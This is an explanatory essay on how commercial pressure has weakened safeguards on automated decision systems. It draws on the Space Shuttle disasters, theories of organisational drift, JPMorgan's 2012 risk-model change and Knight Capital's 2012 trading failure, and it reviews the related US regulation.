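# How commercial pressure has weakened safeguards on automated decision systems

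## What counts as a safeguard, and as its erosion

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or supplies a number or recommendation used to make one, with little or no human judgement in each case. Banks use such systems to measure risk and approve loans, insurers to assess claims, and social media companies to remove posts and advertisements. The software handles far more cases than people could check, and a mistake in it repeats across all of them, so companies run safeguards alongside it. A safeguard is anything that people put in place to prevent or limit harm from such a system.

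Safeguards cost money because they slow decisions, turn customers away and take up staff time. The people who set and keep them therefore work under commercial pressure, meaning pressure from revenue, cost, competitors or deadlines. The question of whether that pressure weakened a safeguard arises in cases as different as JPMorgan's risk limits in 2012, Boeing's flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and Meta's thresholds for scam advertisements and harmful posts.

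### Kinds of safeguard and ways they weaken

Most safeguards on automated systems belong to one of five kinds:

- A limit, such as a cap on the money that a trading program may put at risk in a day. A hard limit enforces itself, and the person it binds cannot override it. A soft limit only warns or reports, or gives way when that person overrides it.
- A backup, such as a second sensor that keeps one faulty reading from steering a machine.
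- Human review, such as a loan officer who reads the file before the bank acts on the software's advice to refuse.
- Independent validation, which is testing by people who do not answer to those who profit from approval. A separate team might run a bank's risk model on past data before traders may use it.
- A stop, such as a switch that halts all of a program's orders at once.

Erosion means that a safeguard becomes less protective without a matching fall in the risk it guards against. There are six common routes to it:

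- Someone raises the limit. The trading program may now risk $20 million a day, where the cap used to be $10 million.
- Someone changes the measure behind the limit. The cap stays at $10 million, but a new formula rates the same trades as half as risky.
- Exceptions multiply. An exception is a recorded decision to let a case through although it fails the rule, and a hundred of them a month amount to a different rule.
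- Someone switches the safeguard off, perhaps for a test or a busy week, and nobody switches it back on.
- Nobody extends the safeguard to a new system. The old program had a stop switch and its replacement goes live without one.
- The safeguard survives in name while its staff or time shrinks. Reviewers who had ten minutes for each case now have one.

A higher limit or a disabled safeguard tends to leave a dated entry that an outsider can find later. The other four routes can leave the written rule unchanged. Two of them appear in the history of the Space Shuttle, which was not an automated decision system but has an unusually full public record. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts both. NASA put the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets in its most serious class of component,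 where a failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill its crew. That classification was a formal constraint on launching. Managers repeatedly waived it, citing earlier successful flights, until a seal failed and Challenger broke apart in January 1986 with seven people aboard. The loss of Columbia in 2003 followed a change of measure. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and some months before the disaster NASA downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item", although the foam was as dangerous as before.

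### When loosening is not erosion

A threshold is the score at which an automated system acts, and changes to thresholds are the hardest to judge. In a hypothetical example, a payments company's software scores 100,000 payments for fraud and blocks every payment that scores above the threshold. Of the 100,000, 1,000 are fraudulent and 99,000 are legitimate.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Change |
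|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 900 | 600 | 300 fewer |
| Frauds let through | 100 | 400 | 300 more |
| Honest payments wrongly blocked | 1,980 | 198 | 1,782 fewer |
| Share of blocked payments that were fraudulent | 31% | 75% | |

Raising the threshold has quadrupled missed fraud and cut wrongful blocks by nine tenths. Wrongful blocks are also harm that the system does, so whether the change made things worse depends on how harmful each error is. With 300 more missed frauds and 1,782 fewer wrongful blocks, the change does more harm than it prevents if one missed fraud is more than about six times as harmful as one wrongful block. The company has therefore made things worse if a typical fraud empties a pensioner's savings and a typical wrongful block means entering a card number twice. But the higher threshold may well be an improvement if most frauds are small and a block freezes somebody's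 wages for a week.

The change would also be harmless if fraud had declined. If only 250 of the payments were fraudulent, the high threshold would miss 100 of them at the same detection rate, as many as the low threshold missed before.

Commercial pressure affects the threshold because different errors harm different people. A wrongful block costs the company a fee, while the loss from a missed fraud may fall entirely on the victim. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore set a higher threshold than one that counts everybody's, and it can call this a gain in accuracy because three quarters of its blocks are now correct. If managers instead left the threshold alone but exempted a few large merchants, and 300 of the frauds that the software used to block went through those merchants, the victims would be no better off than under the high threshold.

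### Evidence of a commercial motive

Counts like these can show that protection fell, but not why. To attribute a change to commercial pressure, an investigator needs documents from the time that show the motive, the name and position of whoever made the decision, and a record of how objections were handled. A memo that compares lost fees with blocked fraud is better evidence than a recollection offered after the scandal. It also matters whether the head of sales or the head of risk signed the change, and whether objections received a reasoned answer or a manager with a deadline simply overruled them.

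Circumstances alone can mislead badly, as the Challenger launch shows. NASA was short of money from Congress and relied on income from commercial satellite launches, so it needed frequent flights. Engineers at the contractor that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought she was studying "a typical case of misconduct", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After drawing on interviews, hearing transcripts and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". Her summary of the research, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998), reports that the actions the presidential commission had identified as rule violations conformed to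 NASA's rules.

Vaughan argues that production pressure shaped what both managers and engineers regarded as reasonable, before they consciously weighed a decision. If she is right, commercial pressure can cause a safeguard to fail even when nobody has a commercial motive, and a search for incriminating memos will miss such cases.

It is unclear how common deliberate trade-offs are. Vaughan cites a 1989 study by Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which contained evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits. But public bodies are an imperfect guide to companies. Vaughan also cites the Ford Pinto, a car for which Ford compared in writing the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives it would save.

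Outsiders who cannot see a company's internal files have to rely on a weaker test. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, propose checking whether successive changes to AI developers' published safety policies follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They call this a partial discriminator, which seems right. A rule that loosens a week after a rival's product launch is suspicious, but the timing does not show who argued for the change or why.

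### Three accounts of why safeguards fail

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen made cost pressure central to his account of how organisations become unsafe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the organisation towards the safety limit. People constantly vary how they work, and because these pressures favour cheaper and easier variations, the organisation drifts until an ordinary variation takes it past that limit.

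Backups do not stop this drift. Rasmussen explains that where several defences overlap, breaching one has no visible effect, so the person responsible gets no signal that anything is wrong. That person's actual safety margin also depends on whether colleagues have breached their own defences. Under sustained cost pressure, he concludes, such defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time". In his example, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the vessel's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each been economising locally, and none of them could see the combined result. He thought campaigns for a better safety culture help only while they continue to counter the pressure, and he preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it.

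A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. This suggests that his argument is coherent, but the simulation can hardly confirm his assumptions because it was built on them.

Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger describes what she called the normalisation of deviance, which concerns how people interpret warnings they do see. When a shuttle came back with damaged booster seals, engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk. They analysed it, found a local cause, fixed that, and recorded the remaining risk as acceptable. They then judged the next anomaly against this new baseline. Vaughan stresses that the signals looked weak at the time, because most flights had no such trouble and the damage seemed random. That description fits the early flights better than the late ones. Sedlar and colleagues report damage to the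 primary seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the disaster, including nine of the last ten, which means only five of the first 14 had such damage.

NASA's formal review before each flight did not correct the belief. Reviewers from outside the team questioned its work aggressively, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and they could challenge only what the team chose to present. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labour hides information even when nobody is concealing it. On her account, an organisation can carry out every check and still lose the protection the checks are meant to provide.

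Her findings also raise doubts about Rasmussen's remedy. The engineers already had the evidence about the seals, and making a danger visible does little for people who have learned to see it as normal. They would need someone who does not see it as normal and has the power to act.

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties of a system are enough to cause a disaster, even without drift or reinterpretation. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways no designer foresaw and no operator can follow. The second is tight coupling, meaning that a failure in one part spreads before anybody can intervene. In a system with both, small failures will occasionally combine and bring the whole down, however careful everyone is. *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow's book on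 the subject, adds that extra safeguards can make matters worse because they add complexity. The publisher of the updated edition gives the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example, because tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow favoured splitting systems into separate modules so that failures stay local, and abandoning those with catastrophic potential that cannot be split.

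Perrow's theory seems to cover fewer disasters than its fame suggests. If it covered most of them, commercial pressure would be a side issue. Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Perrow himself later drew the line narrowly, writing in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that a normal accident is one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe". By that standard he ruled out Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez, BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima, attributing them all to management failures that complexity had aided but not caused. Rasmussen had already attributed Bhopal and Chernobyl to cost pressure, so the two rivals largely agree about those disasters.

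Perrow's definition can also be used to check individual cases. If the documents show that managers ignored warnings or dropped safeguards to save money, complexity alone was not enough to cause the failure. His explanation should be considered first when the documents show that safeguards were intact and people were trying hard.

### Why investigated disasters mislead

All three writers worked mainly from disasters, because commissions and courts obtain internal documents after people have died or a great deal of money has been lost. Nobody holds an inquiry into a company that loosened a limit and came to no harm, or one that resisted the same pressure for 20 years. Records of disasters can therefore show a good deal about how safeguards erode, but very little about how often loosening one causes harm. Barkett and colleagues concede this about their own cases, which they chose for the quality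 of the records.

They are less careful with the wider literature. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every industry examined. But Sedlar and colleagues found their 33 papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and close variants, then discarded papers that did not discuss the idea, so they were almost certain to find it in every industry. Most of the literature was conceptual, and the review left out finance.

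Hindsight distorts investigations. Rasmussen observed that people at work practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly. After any accident, an investigator will easily find somebody who broke a rule, and the breach will look like the cause even if people had broken the same rule every day for years without consequence.

The shuttle disaster is a different sort of example. Afterward, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found an unmistakable link between cold and damage. Vaughan notes that the engineers who argued against the launch had the same data but had not charted it that way. They were rushing that night to meet a deadline they had set themselves, so that a decision would come before costly launch preparations began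 at midnight, and they had no way of knowing which comparison would later seem obvious.

The chart was convincing because it covered every launch, including those that had gone well. To support a general claim that commercial pressure weakens safeguards, a study would similarly need to compare companies under more and less pressure, including companies where nothing went wrong.

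## JPMorgan's risk limits in 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank holding company in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded by a small team in London. The senior trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that the press called him the London Whale. People made the trades, but an automated statistical model estimated how much the bank might lose, and the bank used that estimate to check whether the traders were within their limits. When the estimate exceeded the limits in January, the bank briefly raised one of them and then replaced the model.

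The case is unusually well documented. A Senate inquiry published about 300 pages of findings and 600 pages of exhibits, and JPMorgan published a long account by its own task force. The case also allows a small comparison within JPMorgan, because its investment bank had limits on its positions that the London team lacked.

### How Value at Risk works

Value at Risk, or VaR, estimates the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a set period. JPMorgan's limits used a one-day period and a 95% confidence level, so the bank expected to lose more than the VaR on about one trading day in 20.

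Suppose a bank applies the price movements from each of 100 past days to its current positions. On 95 of those days the portfolio would have made money or lost no more than $80 million. On the other five it would have lost $84 million, $90 million, $105 million, $150 million and $400 million. The VaR is $80 million, which is within the traders' limit of $95 million.

The VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. If the $400 million loss were $4 billion, the VaR would still be $80 million. But it grows with the portfolio, so if the traders double every position, the VaR becomes $160 million and they are over the limit.

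They can get back under the limit by selling positions, or the bank can raise the limit to $160 million. The bank can also adopt a formula that calculates smaller losses from the same 100 days. If the formula halves every loss, the VaR falls back to $80 million, but the bank still holds twice as much as before and could lose twice as much.

### The plan of December 2011

The team belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office managed about $350 billion, mostly in safe bonds. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) recounts that it also began trading credit derivatives in 2006. Its main contracts were credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays premiums, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. The buyer need not own any of the debt, so either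 side can use the contract simply to bet.

JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge against its other credit losses. It had also been profitable, with revenues of $1.05 billion in 2009 and $453 million in 2011. The bankruptcy of American Airlines in November 2011 alone brought in between $400 million and $550 million.

In December 2011, ahead of stricter international rules known as Basel III, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets. These are a bank's holdings adjusted for how risky each one is. Regulators use the total to decide how much capital the bank must have, and because capital is expensive, a lower total saves money.

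A bank's own models supply much of the risk adjustment for its trading positions, so a unit can cut its risk-weighted assets by selling positions or by changing the models. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes a December plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, more than half of it through changes to models. Because of the cost of capital, the unit was already counting on lower readings before it went over its VaR limit. The plan is much better evidence of a commercial motive than the timing of the new model alone. It does not prove bad faith, since a bank that thinks its models overstate risk can reasonably expect a saving from correcting them.

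The traders had also been told to keep trading costs low and to preserve the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies, which was hard to reconcile with shrinking the portfolio. Selling was costly because few dealers traded these contracts and the gap between buying and selling prices was wide. On 26 January 2012 Iksil proposed buying more protection on risky companies and covering part of the cost by selling larger amounts of protection on safer ones. The unit approved the idea and began at once.

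This strategy makes a portfolio grow quickly. For example, if protection on $10 billion of risky debt costs 5% a year, or $500 million, a trader who earns 1% a year for protecting safe debt has to insure $50 billion of it to cover that cost. Over the first quarter, the London team made more than 4,300 trades, and the net amount of debt its contracts covered rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

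### January 2012

At the start of the year the unit had a VaR limit of $95 million and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million. From 16 to 19 January the portfolio pushed both the unit and the bank over their limits, and staff reported this to Dimon. On 23 January Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The unit also had a temporary limit of $105 million. Zeissler and colleagues put the portfolio's VaR on 27 January at $126 million, which was above the unit's temporary limit.

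On 30 January the bank approved a new VaR model for the unit, which cut the figure by about half, from $126 million to about $63 million. On paper, the unit went from well over its original $95 million limit to about $32 million below it.

The temporary increase was the more defensible of the two decisions, though it looks bad in hindsight. It raised the bank's limit by 12%, it had an end date, and two senior executives approved it. The new model had a much larger effect. When measured risk halves and the limit stays the same, traders can hold about twice as much, which has the same effect as raising a $95 million limit to $190 million, but without anyone having to ask Dimon for the increase.

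The change was also harder for outsiders to see. JPMorgan's earnings release of 13 April appeared to show that the unit's average VaR had fallen from $69 million in the last quarter of 2011 to $67 million in the first quarter of 2012, and it did not mention that the model had changed. The portfolio had tripled that quarter, but an investor would reasonably have concluded that the unit was taking about as much risk as before.

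On the day the bank approved the model, Iksil himself told his manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, that he was worried about the new strategy. He suggested letting the positions expire, but the trading continued for nearly eight more weeks.

### How the model passed review

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the unit, developed the VaR model in October and November 2011. According to the bank's task force, he had not built one before and had too little support.

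At JPMorgan, an independent Model Review Group outside the unit had to approve new models. But the unit was over its limits, and its staff pressed the reviewers to finish. They approved the new model one day before the bank's temporary limit expired. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had made the reviewers hurry, and thought it might have made them more willing to overlook problems.

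The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures by hand from one to the next. The reviewers recorded that this was prone to error, but approved the model on condition that the unit automate the process. Neither they nor the unit's risk staff then checked whether the unit had done so.

The spreadsheets also contained formula errors. One step was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, this halved every movement that went through that step. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not say by how much.

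There is no sign that anyone made this mistake on purpose, but pressure can help explain why it survived. Traders who are over a limit have a strong reason to look for errors that overstate their risk and very little reason to look for errors that understate it. If the formula had doubled the VaR, somebody in the unit would probably have found the mistake within days.

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, after the losses had become public. Under that model, the unit's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, compared with the $67 million the bank had reported in April.

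### Did the old model overstate the risk?

The traders argued that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and they could have been right. The portfolio combined large positions in opposite directions, so if the cost of protection rose generally, some contracts would gain and others would lose. A crude model can miss part of that offset and give too high a figure. If the old model was doing this, the limit was preventing trades that were safer than they looked, and replacing the model with a better one would have been a real improvement.

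The usual way to check whether a VaR model overstates or understates risk is a back-test, which compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed. Losses should exceed a sound 95% VaR on about three of the first quarter's 64 trading days. Almost no losses will exceed the VaR if the model overstates risk, and too many will if it understates risk. JPMorgan's reviewers asked for only limited back-testing before they approved the new model.

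A later back-test on the unit's own books would have been unreliable, because from late January the traders were valuing their positions too favourably. The normal practice was to use the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. In March a junior trader, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet of the gap between the values he reported and the midpoint values. Zeissler and colleagues give the gap as $269 million on 14 March and $498 million on 15 March. At midpoint prices, the portfolio's result for 15 March was therefore $229 million worse than the unit reported. That difference is more than three times the average VaR under the new model, and also well above the average under the old one.

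On 10 April, the first trading day after the press stories, the portfolio lost $415 million, about six times the new model's average VaR and three times the old one's. Some of the loss probably occurred on earlier days, since the unit first reported a loss of $6 million and revised it to $395 million within 90 minutes.

The old model may still have exaggerated the risk in calmer conditions, when the portfolio was smaller. But there is little support for halving the estimate, and an arithmetic error caused part of the reduction. The sensible course in January would have been to run both models side by side for a few months while keeping the old figure for the limit. If the new model had then proved better, the bank could have adopted it and set a new limit to match. The unit would have had to give up some trades and wait longer for its planned capital saving.

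Keeping the old model might not have prevented the loss, since the bank had just granted one temporary increase in the VaR limit and might have granted another. But VaR was the figure that reached Dimon in January and that investors saw in the accounts. The new model halved it, so the people with the most power to intervene lost the warning they were most likely to notice.

### The other warnings

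The unit had several other measures of risk, and they gave plenty of warning.

| Measure | What it estimates | Early 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit spread basis point value | Change in the portfolio's value if the cost of protection moves by 0.01 percentage points | Over its $5 million limit from 6 January until May |
| Comprehensive Risk Measure | Loss over a year in extreme conditions | $3.2 billion on 18 January, $6.3 billion on 22 February |
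| Credit Spread Widening 10% | Change in value if the cost of protection rises by a tenth on every position | Over its limit on 22 March |
| Stress loss | Loss in a severe market scenario | Over its limit on 29 March |

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's limits and advisory levels between January and the end of April, about four per trading day. All of them were soft limits, unlike those that some trading software enforces automatically. A breach that happens every day soon seems normal, as the damaged seals did in Vaughan's account of the Space Shuttle, although the shuttle engineers did at least analyse the damage before accepting it.

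When the Comprehensive Risk Measure, shown in the second row of the table, came out at $6.3 billion, the unit's head of market risk, Peter Weiland, dismissed it as "garbage". The final loss was at least $6.2 billion. The match is partly luck, because the measure estimates losses in a very rare bad year, and the actual loss grew after other investors learned of JPMorgan's positions and traded against them. But one official measure of the portfolio's risk had doubled within five weeks while another had halved, so at least one of them had to be misleading. The unit disregarded the one that would have required it to shrink the portfolio.

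One limit did work, although it was no harder to override than the others. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, considered Credit Spread Widening 10% its most important limit, so when she learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached it the day before, she ordered the traders to stop.

By then the order could only stop the portfolio from growing. After JPMorgan corrected the traders' valuations, its first-quarter loss was about $1.4 billion. More than three quarters of the total loss came later, while the bank was trying to exit its positions, which took the rest of the year.

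A one-day VaR estimates what a portfolio might lose by tomorrow at market prices, but a trader who holds a large part of a small market cannot sell at those prices. The usual safeguard is a concentration limit, which caps how much of one contract or market a trader may hold. JPMorgan's investment bank had concentration limits, but the Chief Investment Office did not. Such a limit would have applied directly to position size, so a new VaR formula could not have loosened it.

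The comparison is suggestive because both divisions had the same chief executive and capital rules, but they also differed in other ways. The task force concluded that senior managers gave the unit's risk management less scrutiny than that of the divisions that served clients. The unit had no official chief risk officer of its own until January 2012, and its risk committee first met that year on 28 March. Better limits might have helped little in a unit where nobody had the standing to insist on them. Statistical studies of bank risk managers have since examined this question.

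The unit's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), did not act on the breaches either, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that it had received reports showing them. From late January to March, JPMorgan failed to send some of the required monthly reports, and the OCC did not ask for them. The OCC had assigned none of its London staff to examine the London office. Zeissler and colleagues note that regulators later admitted that the press stories of 6 April had surprised them. In the autumn of 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay American and British regulators a total of $1.02 billion.

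### The US guidance on model risk

In April 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued joint guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The regulators asked banks to assign clear responsibility for their models, validate them, and compare the models' results with what later happened. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who know enough to find a model's faults and have the incentive and influence to get them corrected.

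RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) describes the guidance as the de facto standard for insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies as well as banks. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks and their service providers relied heavily on it.

The guidance had been in force for almost ten months when JPMorgan approved the new VaR model. The bank had the review group that the guidance called for, and the reviewers knew enough to spot the manual spreadsheets, but they seem to have lacked influence. They could attach a condition to their approval, but under pressure from a unit that was over its limits, they approved the model before the unit had met that condition. A bank can set up every committee that such guidance recommends and still leave its reviewers unable to delay a model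 that the business wants.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rescinded the 2011 guidance and issued a replacement. The new text still covers testing, validation, comparison with outcomes, and clear responsibilities. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

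The new definition would still cover a model like the one JPMorgan adopted in 2012. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind people do in spreadsheets, but includes complex methods that use statistical or financial theory to produce estimates. VaR is such a method, whatever software it runs on.

It is unclear how much protection the change removes. The old guidance did not prevent the failure at JPMorgan, so losing it may matter less. But it helped reviewers who wanted to delay a profitable model, because they could argue that approving the model too early might bring criticism from the bank's supervisor, and the 2026 guidance removes that argument.

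It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators said this was because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI and manage the risks of their models.

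## Knight Capital and the trading controls that became law

Six months after JPMorgan approved its new VaR model, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. JPMorgan had raised a limit and then changed how it measured risk, whereas Knight had never connected its limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's limit was low enough to have stopped the trading almost at once. A federal rule that took effect the year before required brokers to make this kind of connection.

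Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets.

### The eighth server

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

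Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without end if anything switched it on again.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join the Retail Liquidity Program, the New York Stock Exchange's upcoming scheme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

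On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

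Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

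### The $2 million limit

The unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the total value of shares owned and shares owed. By the end, Knight's gross position was $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. If it had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million within the first second.

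The limit did not block any orders because Knight had not linked it to order entry. Staff watched positions on a screen called PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know the limit and notice that the account had passed it. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell which of the account's several sources of trades was responsible.

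A hard limit of $2 million on that account might have been impractical, because unmatched trades could plausibly exceed it on a busy day, and a firm that halted all its business each time would soon raise it. But a much higher limit would still have contained the loss. If the position had grown at an even pace, a $100 million cap would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million, assuming losses were proportional to the position.

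Knight already had versions of the missing safeguards elsewhere. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also checked for erroneous orders in the systems that fed the router. One of those systems recorded that the 212 orders had been filled, but Knight had not set it up to send that information to SMARS. Knight had never extended these safeguards to the router, the last point at which it could stop an order, though nobody had loosened them elsewhere.

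### What the deadline can explain

The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, and it began on 1 August. Knight therefore had 29 days from approval to prepare for a launch date it did not control, and it had a business reason to be ready on the first day. This was commercial pressure, but the SEC found that Knight lacked controls, not that it had decided to put revenue ahead of safety.

The deadline also cannot explain the older faults, because Knight left Power Peg on its servers nine years before the launch and moved the counter two years later. Haste may have contributed to the technician missing a server, but the SEC cited no evidence of that, and Knight had no required check for the technician to skip.

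The evidence is better that Knight responded narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011 Knight tested its recovery systems over a weekend, and on the Monday one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted the hours of the system involved, made that system stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

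Knight might have neglected the router to save money, but the SEC reported no rejected budget request or overruled objection that would show it. The lack of such a report is only weak evidence that none existed, because the SEC did not have to prove a motive to establish a breach, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

More protection would have served Knight's own interests. In the earlier example of payment fraud, a company could profit from a weak threshold because the victims bore the losses. Knight bore most of the cost of its failure, and a second technician would have cost very little by comparison. It seems more likely that nobody had considered the risk than that somebody had weighed and accepted it.

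### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) has these main requirements:

- Under paragraph (b), a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and must keep a written description of them.
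- Paragraph (c)(1) requires financial limits that work before a trade. The broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that breach set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates.
- Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal requirements. For example, the controls must block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and must keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems.
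- Under paragraph (d), the broker must have direct and exclusive control of all this. It may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but never the financial limits.
- Paragraph (e) requires a review at least once a year and prompt attention to any problems. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Paragraph (c)(1) requires hard limits, not just warnings. Paragraph (d) stops customers from loosening their own limits, and the SEC allowed only limited exceptions when it published the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010). The rule offers less protection when a broker trades with its own money, because the broker then sets its own limits, and the rule does not require anyone outside the trading desk to set them.

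Brokers had to comply with part of the rule from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November. Knight's compliance department led an assessment before the first date and concluded that the firm complied. The assessment consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked, which is a poor way to find missing ones. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Until July 2012, Knight's written description of its controls also left out the desk that had lost $7.5 million the previous autumn.

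In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that it was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the firm was compliant. The eight senior employees who had signed similar statements beforehand believed this too. A certificate can deter an executive from lying, but correct wording would have changed nothing here, because all nine people were sincere and relied on reviews that had never examined the risk.

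Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, mentions two earlier cases brought by exchanges, one of them in December 2011. It also points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn its scope from cases like this one.

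WilmerHale noticed that several of the findings, such as the untested code and the missing second check, resembled a separate proposal the SEC was then considering. That proposal became Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which covers how exchanges and certain other firms develop, test and monitor critical software. It does not apply to brokers in general. In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to more firms. These included certain brokers, according to Stinson LLP's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*. On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew that proposal and 13 others, and Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* reports that the agency does not intend to finalize them. The SEC can still punish careless software changes under the general wording of paragraph (b), as it did with Knight, but most brokers have no detailed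 rule to follow.

The market access rule seems not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. A July 2025 notice, summarised in PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025), sought comments on continuing the rule's record-keeping requirements and described the same duties as before. In February 2026 the SEC exempted more small brokers from its risk-assessment rules, which are separate from the market access rule (InvestmentNews, *SEC raises broker-dealer exemption threshold for Exchange Act risk assessment rules*, 2026). Larger changes may follow, since Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reports that the SEC could propose amendments to Regulation NMS, its main set of rules for stock trading, in early 2027.

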